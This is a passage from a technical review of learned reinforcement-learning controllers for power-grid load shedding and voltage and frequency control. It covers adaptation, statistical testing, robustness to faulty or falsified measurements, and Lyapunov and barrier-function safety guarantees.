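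The evidence on forecast error is weaker. The policy performed well although load and generation had shifted by two to three points since adaptation, slightly more than the expected error. However, there was no comparison with a perfect forecast, so how much the error reduced performance is unknown. The search also used the exact air-conditioner settings used in the test, which no utility would have. And the researchers changed generation by scaling all the generators together. That is little evidence of how the policy would perform if solar output fell and gas plants elsewhere replaced it, because that would also change where the reactive power comes from.

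### Broad training, full retraining and gradient-based methods

The simplest alternative is to train a single policy across widely varied conditions, as with the standard PARS policy. Yu and colleagues argue that such a policy trades some performance in every condition for robustness, since it has to suit very different conditions without information about which one applies. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption*, add that robust training can handle only a limited mismatch between training and use. A practical advantage of a single policy is that the utility has only one controller to test.

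Full retraining could produce a policy designed for the new forecast, but in the 14.1 minutes that adaptation takes, the same cluster would complete only about 12 of the 500 rounds in a standard training run. This comparison may be out of date, because the learned surrogate from *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* cut training on a version of the 300-bus problem to about 13 minutes. If that speed held for a new forecast, a utility could retrain within the hour, but the surrogate would first have to be accurate for the new condition. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

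Gradient-based meta-learning is a compromise between the two. The best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a few training steps lead to a good policy for any of the tasks. It can in principle produce more behaviours than a short vector, because every weight can change. But Huang and colleagues point out that each step must be small to keep learning stable, so a few steps may not change the policy enough. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated hopping robot, allowing 25 trials for adaptation. The vector search did better than MAML both inside and outside the training range.

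Another difficulty, according to Deng and colleagues, is that when tasks vary widely, there may be no single starting point close to a good policy for all of them. *Research on Optimal Power Grid Scheduling Based on Transfer Reinforcement Learning* also treats MAML's unstable training as a problem, and smooths the updates to the starting weights to reduce the instability.

### Adaptation methods in 2026

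Recent work on power systems mostly adapts the weights and uses fewer practice runs to do so. ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, study how to restore power to essential customers from local batteries, generators, wind and solar after an outage. Their program trains on 32 tasks in turn. After each one it moves the starting weights φ part of the way towards the weights φ̂ that worked for that task:

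φ ← φ + η(φ̂ − φ),

where η gets smaller as training goes on. On a new task the policy needed 2 to 4 practice episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for one trained from scratch. In 15 test scenarios it restored an average of 96% of load, against 82% for MPC and 44% for MAML. It did not always start well. On one of six tasks listed in detail, its score before adaptation was below that of a policy starting from scratch.

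The same paper tests the effect of errors in wind and solar forecasts, but on policies trained without meta-learning. With a two-hour forecast, raising the error from 0 to 25% reduced the policies' reward from 18.95 to 16.64 and MPC's from 19.98 to 12.86. MPC fell behind once the error reached 10%. Each error level had its own separately trained policy, so the result supports including realistic forecast errors in training but does not show that adaptation makes a policy tolerate them.

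For battery storage in buildings, adaptation helped only when the new task resembled the old ones. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh, 2026) reports that meta-trained policies needed about 70,000 simulated steps to reach a given reward, compared with 250,000 for a policy pre-trained on one building and 400,000 for one trained from scratch. But when the training buildings used energy very differently from the test buildings, the meta-trained policies did worse than ones that started from random weights. For a grid operator, this means adaptation can make matters worse if the new condition differs too much from those in training.

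Very different emergencies can interfere with one another during training, because two faults may call for opposite changes to the same weights and averaging those changes helps with neither. *Active Distribution Network Voltage Control Strategy Considering the Emergency Faults*, by An, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this problem for controllers that adjust solar inverters on local networks after faults. For each layer of the neural network, the researchers measure how far the changes agree across tasks and slow the updates where they conflict. On a 33-node distribution network, the policies earned high rewards in all 50 test scenarios after 15 adaptation steps. The researchers leave safety constraints to future work.

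These three studies show that adaptation can save a lot of training, but none of them simulates motors that stall within tenths of a second. The 2021 experiment remains the closest evidence for emergency load shedding.

### When to reuse, adapt, retrain or withdraw a policy

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as worthwhile when it prevents mistakes that would cost more than the retraining itself, so the decision depends on the current model's future performance, which the operator has to predict. This is especially hard for emergency control because a policy may go months without facing a severe fault, and its everyday performance gives almost no warning that it has become outdated. The operator has to judge whether it is outdated mainly by how far the grid has moved from the conditions in training.

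The 300-bus results suggest a rough division:

| Situation | Choice | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is within about 2% of the condition used for the last adaptation | Reuse | None |
| It has moved further, but the network is the same and the condition is within or near the training range | Adapt | 14 minutes |
| The network layout, the equipment or the season differs from training | Retrain | 11.6 hours |
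| No suitable update is ready, or the update fails its tests | Withdraw, and rely on the fixed relays | Almost none |

The hardest decision is when to retrain the controller instead of adapting it. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) describes one possible check for a related task, classifying grid conditions as secure or insecure. When the network layout changes, the software compares the new layout with those in its training data to determine whether the model needs new data and retraining. A load-shedding controller could use a similar check. Engineers would set its limits by finding the point where adaptation stops helping.

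Updating the controller only when measurements of drift or reliability cross a threshold suits a grid better than updating it on a fixed schedule, though a schedule would be simpler. An unexpected line outage can make a day-old policy obsolete, while little may change in a calm week. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares threshold-based updating with three other approaches for a model that assesses loans: leaving it alone, recalibrating it periodically, and retraining it in every period.

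Withdrawing the policy is not necessarily safer, because the fixed relays failed in more than half of the earlier tests on the 300-bus network. A slightly outdated policy may still do better than the relays, so the operator needs to compare the two under the new condition.

### Each update creates a controller that nobody has tested

A utility that adapts its controller every hour uses 8,760 different controllers a year. A new vector can change how the controller responds to the same measurements, so test results for yesterday's controller are only indirect evidence about today's. If the utility stops updating, it keeps a thoroughly tested controller, but the tests covered conditions that no longer apply.

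A short vector makes this conflict easier to manage, because the utility can test many of its possible values in advance. If the vector has two numbers, as in the robot experiment, and engineers allow 20 values for each, there are 400 possible controllers. Running each through 1,440 scenarios takes 576,000 rollouts, or a little over an hour at the speed of the standard training run. Adaptation could then choose only from the vectors that passed. It might miss a slightly better vector between two permitted values, and the scenarios would still come from the day-ahead forecast. A method that changes 75,000 weights has too many possible controllers to test this way.

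The utility could also test each adapted controller just before use, on faults that the vector search did not include. At the same speed, 1,440 test rollouts would take less than half a minute. Human review would be the larger obstacle, because an engineer could not study new test results every hour as carefully as those for a controller's first approval. Software would therefore have to apply pass marks that people had agreed beforehand.

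*Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the difference between an operator's simulation and the grid's measured response, then adds that difference to the simulation. On a 68-bus network, this reduced the simulation's error by 86 to 88%. The "real" grid was another simulation with different settings, and the disturbances were sudden load changes, not short circuits. When the researchers changed that grid again, they updated the correction with only 50 new recorded events, plus some of the original 1,000 to keep the network accurate on those.

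Such corrections could address errors that adapting the policy does not. But every earlier test of the policy was run in the old simulator, which the utility now considers wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend testing an updated model on events kept out of its training, comparing it with the previous model, and accepting it only if its errors stay below set limits. The utility would then also need to retest the policy in the new simulator.

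### One day with a steep evening solar ramp

The 300-bus network, which has a normal demand of about 22,600 MW, provides an example of how these times would fit together. If solar output fell steadily from 6,000 MW at 17:00 to zero at 20:00, while demand stayed level and other plants made up the difference, the mix of generation would change by 2,000 MW an hour.

Yu and colleagues warn that their method assumes the environment doesn't change much while a vector is in use. That is reasonable for an eight-second emergency but not for a three-hour ramp, so the controller will need several vectors. If it tolerates a total mismatch of 2.5% of demand, or 565 MW, and the forecast error takes up 1%, about 340 MW remains for the ramp. Solar output changes by that much in ten minutes, so each vector can serve for about ten minutes on either side of its target time. The 2.5% is only a guess for this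 case, because the experiment scaled all the generators together. A utility would have to measure the tolerance for its own ramp.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 18:00, the day before | Engineers choose training conditions from the forecast, including earlier, later and steeper ramps |
| 19:00 to 06:36 | Day-ahead training |
| 06:36 to 15:00 | Engineers test the policy and approve a set of vectors, or keep the previous policy |
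| 17:30 | The search begins for the vector with a target time of 18:10 |
| 17:44 | The search ends and the acceptance test begins |
| 17:50 | The search begins for the next vector, with a target time of 18:30 |
| 18:00 | If the first vector has passed, it goes into use for 20 minutes |
| 20:00 | The ramp ends and hourly adaptation resumes |

One computing cluster can only just keep up, with about six minutes between searches. The Texas grid would need a different plan because its training would have to begin almost five days ahead.

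Suppose clouds arrive and solar output at 18:00 is 1,000 MW below the forecast. The error is 4.4% of demand, well beyond the assumed tolerance, and a new search could not finish before 18:14. But solar output is now at the level forecast for 18:30, and the search for the 18:30 vector ends at 18:04. If that vector passes its test, the operator could put it into use about a quarter of an hour early. Until then, the operator has to choose between a vector meant for higher solar output and the fixed relays.

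## Testing the finished controller on conditions it has not seen

Every new or updated controller should pass a test before it goes into use, so a utility needs to know how much confidence a pass justifies. The largest published test of a learned load-shedding controller used 56,000 simulated scenarios on the synthetic Texas grid.

### The Texas test

The grid has a peak load of over 50,000 MW. Huang and colleagues let the policy shed load at 258 buses, each with at least 50 MW of motors, around Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio. (Their counts for the four cities add up to 268, not 258.) Every 0.1 seconds the policy receives 726 numbers, which are the voltages at 468 high-voltage buses and the fraction of load still connected at each of the 258 buses where it can shed load. It can then disconnect up to 20% of the original load at any of those 258 buses.

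Training had three stages. The team first trained a separate policy for each load centre on randomly chosen scenarios. It then mixed in a fixed number of difficult cases, which the program identified by their low scores. Finally, it trained the policies together, because a fault near the boundary between two load centres can lower the voltage in both. Each round of the 110-hour run used 1,200 of the 14,000 training scenarios, and scores levelled off after about 200 rounds.

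The team combined 280 new fault buses with 200 new operating conditions and compared the policy with the fixed under-voltage relays. The policy shed 26% less load on average. In one example, a 0.1-second short circuit at a 500-kilovolt bus in the Dallas region, the policy shed about 1,300 MW and met the voltage standard, while the relays shed more than 1,750 MW and failed to meet it.

A saving of 26% would keep many customers connected, but the paper gives only the average. Part of such a saving could come from scenarios in which a policy sheds too little load, so readers also need a count of the scenarios in which voltage recovered.

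### Where the 99.7% comes from

According to the paper's abstract, the policy outperformed the relays in 99.7% of the test scenarios. The detailed results give a lower figure:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| Scenarios that needed no shedding | 2,687 | 18,962 |
| Of these, the policy shed load anyway in | 0 | 48 |
| Scenarios that needed shedding | 11,313 | 37,038 |
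| Policy scored higher than the relays | 99.74% of all scenarios | 94.147% of those that needed shedding |

Even if every test scenario that needed no shedding counted as a win for the policy, it would have won only 96.1% of the whole test. The abstract's 99.7% matches the training result, so the abstract probably reports a training figure as a test result. The figure is also close to the share of no-shedding test scenarios in which the policy took no action, 99.75%, but that share doesn't compare the policy with the relays.

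The policy therefore failed to beat the relays in about 2,170 of the test scenarios that needed shedding, or one in 17, compared with about 36 scenarios out of 14,000 in training. The test scenarios were not harder overall, since 66% of them needed shedding, compared with 81% in training, so the drop is most likely due to the new faults and operating conditions. The team used the adaptable version of its algorithm but doesn't describe adapting the policy to the test conditions, which might have reduced the drop. Huang and colleagues conclude that a small number of extreme cases still need a backup control, though one in 17 is not very small.

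The 48 cases of needless shedding amount to one in every 395 scenarios that required no shedding. Most faults on a real grid also require no shedding. On a grid with 400 such faults a year, a controller with the same error rate would disconnect customers needlessly about once a year. The paper does not report how much load the policy shed in the 48 cases.

### Why a better score does not mean a safe grid

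The comparison with the relays uses the total reward, which combines voltage shortfalls with load shed. In the Dallas example, the policy scored about −1,440 and the relays −1,770. These scores differ by less than a fifth, although only one controller met the voltage standard.

A controller can even score higher by violating the standard, because the large failure penalty that Huang and colleagues use does not apply in the first four seconds after the fault clears. Suppose one controller leaves a single bus at 0.93 p.u. from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. With the weights from the team's 2019 experiment, it loses 260 × 0.02 × 20 steps, or 104 points, for the 0.02 p.u. shortfall. Another controller avoids the shortfall by shedding a further 100 MW and loses 150 points for doing so. The first controller scores 46 points higher, even though it violates the standard for two seconds.

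The 2,170 scenarios that the policy did not win are therefore hard to interpret. It may have restored every voltage in all of them and shed slightly more load than the relays, which would be a minor fault. It may also have left a city with collapsing voltage in some of them. The scenarios it won are also uncertain, because a controller can beat the relays even when both miss the standard. A utility would want to know how often each controller missed it, which the published results don't include.

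### What a run of passed tests can prove

Suppose that a controller passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for medical trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. A controller that passed 56,000 independent tests could still fail about once in 19,000 emergencies. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 would take 300,000 passes.

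The medical article also covers how thoroughly, and for how long, researchers looked for side effects in a trial. An eight-second rollout has a similar limit, because the controller would pass even if the shedding set off a collapse that took three minutes.

The rule can mislead unless the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the events the controller will meet. In the Texas results, the policy shed no load in any of the 2,687 training scenarios that needed none. The rule would put its rate of needless shedding below 0.11%, but the rate in the test was 0.25%. The training scenarios were not a fair sample of later ones, because the policy had learned from them.

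### Why 56,000 runs are not 56,000 independent tests

The test scenarios were new to the policy, but they were not independent of one another. Each of the 280 faults appears 200 times, once with each operating condition. If the policy handles a fault at one bus badly, perhaps because it has no voltage reading nearby, it may fail in most of those 200 runs. The test would then count one weakness up to 200 times. An unusual operating condition could likewise cause failures on many of the 280 faults.

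Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses data of this kind, such as film ratings in which every viewer rates many films and every film has many viewers. Applied to the grid, his model treats the result for fault i and operating condition j as

Xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of the fault, bⱼ is the effect of the operating condition, and εᵢⱼ is whatever is particular to the combination. If A, B and E are the variances of these last three terms, the variance of the average result is

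A/280 + B/200 + E/56,000.

Only the last term is divided by the full 56,000 runs. If faults and operating conditions each account for 10% of the variation and the remaining 80% comes from the particular combination of the two, the test is about as precise as 1,150 independent runs. If the operating condition alone determines whether the controller fails, the test is only as precise as 200 independent runs. A test with no failures would then show that the failure rate is below 1.5%, whereas 56,000 independent runs without a failure would show that it is below 0.005%.

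Owen's remedy is to resample the faults and the operating conditions separately. An analyst draws 280 faults at random from the original 280, allowing repeats, and does the same with the 200 operating conditions. The analyst then calculates the failure rate across all pairings of the drawn faults and conditions, and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of these rates gives a realistic, slightly cautious margin of error. Resampling the 56,000 runs one by one would understate the variance due to faults by a factor of about 200. Owen's method could be applied to the Texas results without further simulation.

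Even 200 may be too high, because the team built its operating conditions from two summer months, and neighbouring hours in the same heat wave are very similar.

Resampling cannot extend the result to emergencies outside the sample. All the Texas scenarios use one dynamic model, and each begins with one short circuit. If 1% of real emergencies were of some other kind, and the controller failed in half of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 0.5%. That is about 90 times the upper limit that 56,000 independent passes would seem to establish. The team also chose its fault buses for severity and coverage, not in proportion to how often faults occur there, so the one-in-17 figure does not predict how often the policy would do worse than the relays in actual service.

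### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Most runs in random testing cover scenarios that the controller handles easily. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that search for failures directly. It divides the work into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The methods are "black-box" because they use only simulation results, not the neural network's weights.

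To find a failure, the search needs a measure of how close each run came to one. For load shedding, this could be the smallest gap between any bus's voltage and the required curve at any moment:

m = min over buses i and times t of [Vᵢ(t) − Vreq(t)].

A negative m means that the controller missed the standard. Suppose m is 0.03 p.u. after a 0.10-second fault at one bus and 0.01 p.u. after a 0.15-second fault there. The search would test a longer fault at that bus before doing more runs at a bus where m is 0.10 p.u. A count of passes couldn't guide this choice, because all of these runs pass.

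A search that only minimises m may find implausible emergencies, such as a long fault during several unrelated outages. Searching for the most likely failure avoids this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) does so by using reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the disturbances another system must respond to. The paper applies this method to a prototype that prevents aircraft collisions. An extension looks for events in which one system fails and another does not. For a utility, the most useful version would look for faults that the existing relays handle and the new controller doesn't, since installing the controller would make those emergencies worse.

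The third task, estimating the failure rate, can use importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is its probability in the test, a failure in scenario x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

Suppose that severe conditions make up 0.1% of emergencies, and the controller fails in a tenth of the severe cases and in no others. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures. If half of the 1,000 tests use severe conditions instead, the controller will fail about 50 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that rate.

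*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, recommends combining these methods by finding the region where failures are likely, concentrating tests there, and then certifying the failure rate statistically.

For grid emergencies, p(x) is the least reliable part of the estimate. If severe conditions make up 1% of emergencies and p(x) assumes 0.1%, the estimated failure rate is ten times too low, and more simulation won't correct it. Wind, solar output and new equipment make p(x) harder to know. Finding a failure doesn't depend on p(x), so the failures found may be more useful than the estimated rate when a controller will face poorly forecast conditions.

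Published tests of learned grid controllers make little use of these methods. The second stage of the Texas training returned to difficult cases, but only among scenarios the designers had already listed. The simulated opponent in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a real search, and learned controllers struggled against it even on a 14-bus network.

### Wrong, late and falsified measurements

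The Texas policy needs 726 numbers every tenth of a second. If each had a 0.1% chance of being missing, at least one would be missing about half the time. Huang and colleagues report no tests with faulty data. Experiments on other grid tasks, from 2025 and 2026, show how much difference such data can make.

Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, used accurate load data to train five policies to adjust generators and reconnect lines on a network based on a 36-substation one. They then fixed the weights and varied only the load data the policies received, using an uncorrected forecast, a forecast corrected with noisy measurements, or the true loads. All 75 runs lasted the full 3,000 steps. When the researchers made the loads' departures from the forecast 1.4 times as large, 45 of 50 runs completed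 all the steps with the uncorrected forecast, 48 with the corrected one and 49 with the true loads.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the 25 runs with each kind of data shared only five load patterns, and five independent passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. In the harder test, Hu and colleagues account for this by averaging the five policies' results within each of the ten load patterns, which gives ten comparisons rather than 50. The corrected forecast gave a better score in nine of the ten, which is much stronger evidence than the difference between 45 and 48 completed runs.

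Delays matter more for controllers that act within fractions of a second. In *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that damps slow oscillations on a 68-bus network by adjusting generators and converters every 0.01 seconds. They trained one version to minimise the average cost, and another that also had to limit how much the cost varied. They tested both with measurements arriving up to 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 seconds late, running 100 scenarios for each limit. The second version did slightly worse on average, but its worst results were much better. It also did better when the simulated network lost 2.5 to 10% of its data packets and the controller had to reuse old readings.

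Kwon and colleagues also tested both versions on a more detailed generator model than the one used in training. This precaution takes little extra work, but the Texas test did not include it. With a delay of 0.10 seconds, a load-shedding policy would base every action on voltages from one step earlier.

Deliberate falsification can do far more damage than random error, because an attacker can choose the changes that mislead the policy most. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) simulates an attacker who knows the policy's weights. The policy sets inverters, batteries and other devices once an hour on a 123-bus distribution network. The attacker calculates how to change each voltage reading, by up to 0.1 p.u., to steer the policy towards its worst action. A one-step attack makes this calculation once, and an iterative attack refines the changes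 20 times.

| Voltage readings | Average score | Voltage violations in 50 simulated days |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −7.11 | 650 |
| One-step attack | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Iterative attack | −19.96 | 5,437 |

The policy scored better under the iterative attack than under the one-step attack but committed 81% more violations, so anyone who compared the attacks by score would have misjudged which was more harmful. The policy was not very good even on correct data, where it averaged one violation every two hours.

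Chung and Zhang then trained new policies on falsified readings. A policy trained against the iterative attack had no violations under either attack. A policy trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the iterative attack. A test should therefore include kinds of attack the designers did not use in training.

An attacker who doesn't know a controller's weights can still learn when to attack. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a controller that relieves overloaded lines on a 14-bus network. It usually kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time when readings failed at random, or when an attacker changed them by up to 10% at every step. Another attacker used reinforcement learning to choose when to attack, and could also replace readings with zero or a huge number.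 It reduced the controller's reward and survival time to below 30% of normal. This attacker changed 53 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the heaviest random errors. That is only about 1.6 times as many, so much of the extra damage must have come from which actions it changed and when.

None of these experiments involves stalled motors or load shedding, so their failure rates can't be applied to the Texas controller. Their methods can still be used to test it, and most would need changes only to the data that the simulator passes to the policy.

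### What a test report should contain

Tjhay and colleagues propose several measures of a controller's performance beyond its total reward. They count how often faulty data changes the controller's action, how long the grid survives, and how long performance takes to recover. They also identify the readings whose errors most often change the action, so a utility would know which instruments to protect or duplicate. They link some of these measures to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard for assessing neural networks, but leave the passing thresholds to be set in later work with grid operators.

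For load shedding, the report should start with how often voltage missed the required curve. The Texas paper supplies part of what a utility would need:

| Measure | Texas result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios in which voltage missed the standard, for each controller | None given |
| Scenarios in which only the new controller missed it | None given |
| Needless shedding | 48 of 18,962 scenarios, with no amounts |
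| Load shed compared with the relays | 26% less on average, with no range |
| Largest voltage shortfall, and highest voltage after shedding | None given |
| Margin of error that allows for shared faults and operating conditions | None given |
| Results with late, missing or false measurements | None given |

The second row is the most important for a utility that already has relays. A controller that prevents 1,000 of the relays' failures and introduces 50 of its own may be a good replacement, but engineers need to see those 50. If they share a fault location or unusually low generation, the utility could keep using the relays under those conditions. The report should also give separate results for conditions inside and outside the training range.

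If the engineers searched for failures, they should report how many runs the search used and the most likely failure it found. Finding no failures in 100,000 runs is much stronger evidence than finding none in 100. They should also choose the severity of the test before they see how the controllers compare. Hu and colleagues set their factor of 1.4 on separate data, before testing the policies with either forecast.

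The report has to identify the exact weights, latent vector and simulator that the engineers tested. If they retrain the policy to correct a failure, the scenario that exposed it becomes training data, and the next test needs new scenarios.

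## Proving limits on what the controller can do

Tests show only what happens in the scenarios that engineers run. A mathematical proof can cover every state within a range, including conditions that nobody forecast, but it applies to a model of the grid and holds only while the model's assumptions do. Methods for limiting learned controllers range in strength from adding a safety term to the training reward, which proves nothing, to computing bounds that contain every trajectory the model allows, which has so far been done only for small grids and mild events.

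### Safety constraints in training

The usual load-shedding reward already penalises low voltage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* adds a separate safety function, f, which is negative whenever any voltage is outside its limits. From 1.5 seconds after the fault clears,

f = 0.275² − max (Vᵢ − 1.225)²,

where the maximum is over all buses. This makes f negative if any voltage is below 0.95 p.u. or above 1.5. Earlier in the recovery the lower limit is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 p.u., as in the required curve. The upper limit stays at 1.5, far above the level at which power plants disconnect, so the function gives almost no protection against overvoltage.

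The training program maximises r + λf, where r is the ordinary reward, f is the safety term and λ is the weight on safety. If any rollout in a round breaks a limit, the program doubles λ for the next round. Otherwise it halves λ, so designers don't have to find the weight by trial and error.

The researchers trained this constrained policy and a standard one on nine scenarios on the 39-bus network, with faults of up to 0.28 seconds at three buses. They then simulated a 0.15-second fault at bus 4. Under the standard policy, three of the four monitored buses missed the half-second deadline for recovering to 0.9 p.u., and two of them also missed the later deadline for 0.95. The constrained policy met the recovery curve at all four. It also did better than the standard policy after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set, but a single new fault is little evidence of how it would handle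 others.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) describes a second approach for the same network, based on a barrier function. A barrier term in a reward is a penalty that typically grows without bound as a voltage approaches the edge of its permitted range, so the policy's reward falls before the voltage leaves that range.

Both approaches discourage violations without ruling them out. The first formally requires only that f be positive on average. If the lowest voltage is 1.0 p.u. in one rollout and 0.93 p.u. in another, f is about 0.025 and −0.011 respectively, so the average is positive even though the second rollout breaks the limit. Doubling λ after every violation makes this less likely, but the program can only respond to violations that occur in its own simulations.

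### Policies that are stable by design

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, show that good training results can be misleading. They trained neural networks to adjust the output of inverters on the 39-bus network when frequency changes. With an ordinary neural network, the training cost fell and levelled off as expected, but when they simulated the finished controller, frequencies and generator angles swung widely. They explain that training can check only a finite number of trajectories, which in their case lasted two seconds each.

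They solve this by restricting the network's form so that no choice of weights can destabilise the model. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the system moves. A ball rolling in a bowl similarly loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom.

One generator connected to a large grid is enough to show the idea. In the generator equation from the simulator, write P for the turbine's power and B sin δ for the electrical power, where δ is the rotor's angle. If an inverter beside the generator cuts its own output by k(ω) when the speed is ω above normal, the equation becomes

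M dω/dt = P − Dω − k(ω) − B sin δ.

If δ* is the steady angle, the energy is

E = ½Mω² + B(cos δ* − cos δ) − P(δ − δ*).

The first term is kinetic energy and the rest is potential energy. Differentiating E, with dδ/dt = ω, and substituting for dω/dt gives

dE/dt = −Dω² − ωk(ω).

If k rises with ω and k(0) = 0, then ω and k(ω) always have the same sign, so the inverter can only remove energy. This holds for any neural network whose output has this shape. Cui and colleagues extend the argument to many generators and add a small extra term to E, which lets them prove that disturbances die away exponentially.

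To guarantee the shape, they build k from straight segments and define the weights so that training cannot produce a segment with a negative slope. The network can still approximate any reasonable rising curve. In their simulations, it performed better than linear droop, the usual rule, which changes an inverter's output in proportion to the frequency deviation.

The proof assumes that lines have no losses, that every voltage stays at 1 p.u., and that the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. It also uses the simple generator model above and requires the grid to have a steady state to settle into. Under those assumptions, it holds for any inertia and any network layout. A wrong wind forecast or an unexpected line outage would therefore not invalidate it, which is a major advantage for a controller trained in advance. The controller also remained stable in simulations with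 more detailed models of generators, turbines and inverters, but the proof does not cover those models.

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the same idea to controllers that respond to accumulated frequency error to return frequency to its normal value. The response must again rise steadily through zero with a limited slope, and the cost of using power at each bus must meet a further condition.

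For voltage, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) guarantees stability by limiting how steeply each controller responds. Suppose that one unit of reactive power changes the voltage at a bus by x, and that the controller corrects a deviation e with k units of reactive power per unit of deviation. After one step the deviation is

e′ = (1 − xk)e,

which shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2/x. With x = 0.5, the limit is 4. A controller with k = 5 would turn a deviation of 0.02 p.u. into −0.03 and then 0.045. The paper optimises a separate limit for each bus. This reduced the average cost by about 5% compared with a single limit for all buses, and by 18% compared with the best linear controller.

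These policies regulate a grid with fairly simple behaviour. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), Lyapunov methods have had limited use in power systems because designers need to know a suitable function beforehand and the methods have difficulty with several complex constraints at once. Load shedding after a fault has both problems. Cui and colleagues' function would not work there because it assumes constant voltage. Utilities also need more than stability, because a frequency that eventually settles may first fall below 59.5 hertz and trip relays.

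### Barrier functions: changing an action only near a limit

A control barrier function keeps a quantity within its limits the whole time. Engineers use it as a filter between the policy and the grid. The filter changes an action only if the action would bring the grid towards a limit too fast, and it makes the smallest change that prevents this.

For frequency, let ω be the deviation from normal in hertz and Δ the largest deviation allowed. The barrier function is

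h = Δ² − ω²,

which is positive inside the permitted band and zero at its edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. Near the edge h is small, so h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A frequency that starts inside the band therefore stays there.

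The filter needs a model to turn this into a limit on the action. Suppose that

M dω/dt = −Dω + w + u,

where w is a disturbance, such as the loss of a power plant, and u is the power that the controller adds. Since dh/dt = −2ω dω/dt, the condition becomes

−2ω(−Dω + w + u)/M ≥ −α(Δ² − ω²).

When frequency is low, ω is negative and −2ω is positive, so dividing by it leaves the inequality the same way round:

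u ≥ Dω − w − αM(Δ² − ω²)/(2|ω|).

Take M = 0.5, D = 0.1, w = −0.3, ω = −0.4, Δ = 0.5 and α = 1, values chosen for simple arithmetic. Then h = 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and

u ≥ −0.04 + 0.3 − 0.056 ≈ 0.204.

If the policy outputs 0.3, the filter passes it unchanged. If the policy outputs 0.1, the filter raises it to 0.204. Frequency then keeps falling, but at 0.11 hertz per second. With no action, it would fall at 0.52 hertz per second and pass the limit in about 0.2 seconds. As frequency approaches the limit, the required power rises to 0.25, just enough to stop the fall.

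A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 5 and the same frequency, the requirement is u ≥ −0.02, so the policy could take no action for the moment and still meet it. Later intervention interferes less with the policy but leaves equipment less time to respond.

The guarantee depends on knowing the disturbance. Suppose the real w is −0.4 because solar output has also dropped, while the filter is still set for −0.3. At the edge of the band, the filter would require only 0.25 when 0.35 is needed to stay within it, and frequency would cross the limit at 0.2 hertz per second. Designers can instead set the filter for the worst disturbance in a given range. If the range extends to −0.4, the filter requires 0.304 in the example instead of 0.204. They then have to forecast only the range, but a wider range makes the filter intervene more often.

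The controller also needs enough power to meet the requirement. If the available inverters could supply only 0.2, no action would satisfy the condition, and frequency would leave the band.

The condition does not involve the policy's weights, so a utility could adapt its policy every hour without proving the filter's guarantee again. For load shedding, however, the filter would need a model of how each block of load affects voltage while motors are stalling. The calculation above also assumes that u can take any value, so if the equipment could shed only whole blocks of load, the filter would have to choose between them.

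### Reachability: enclosing every trajectory

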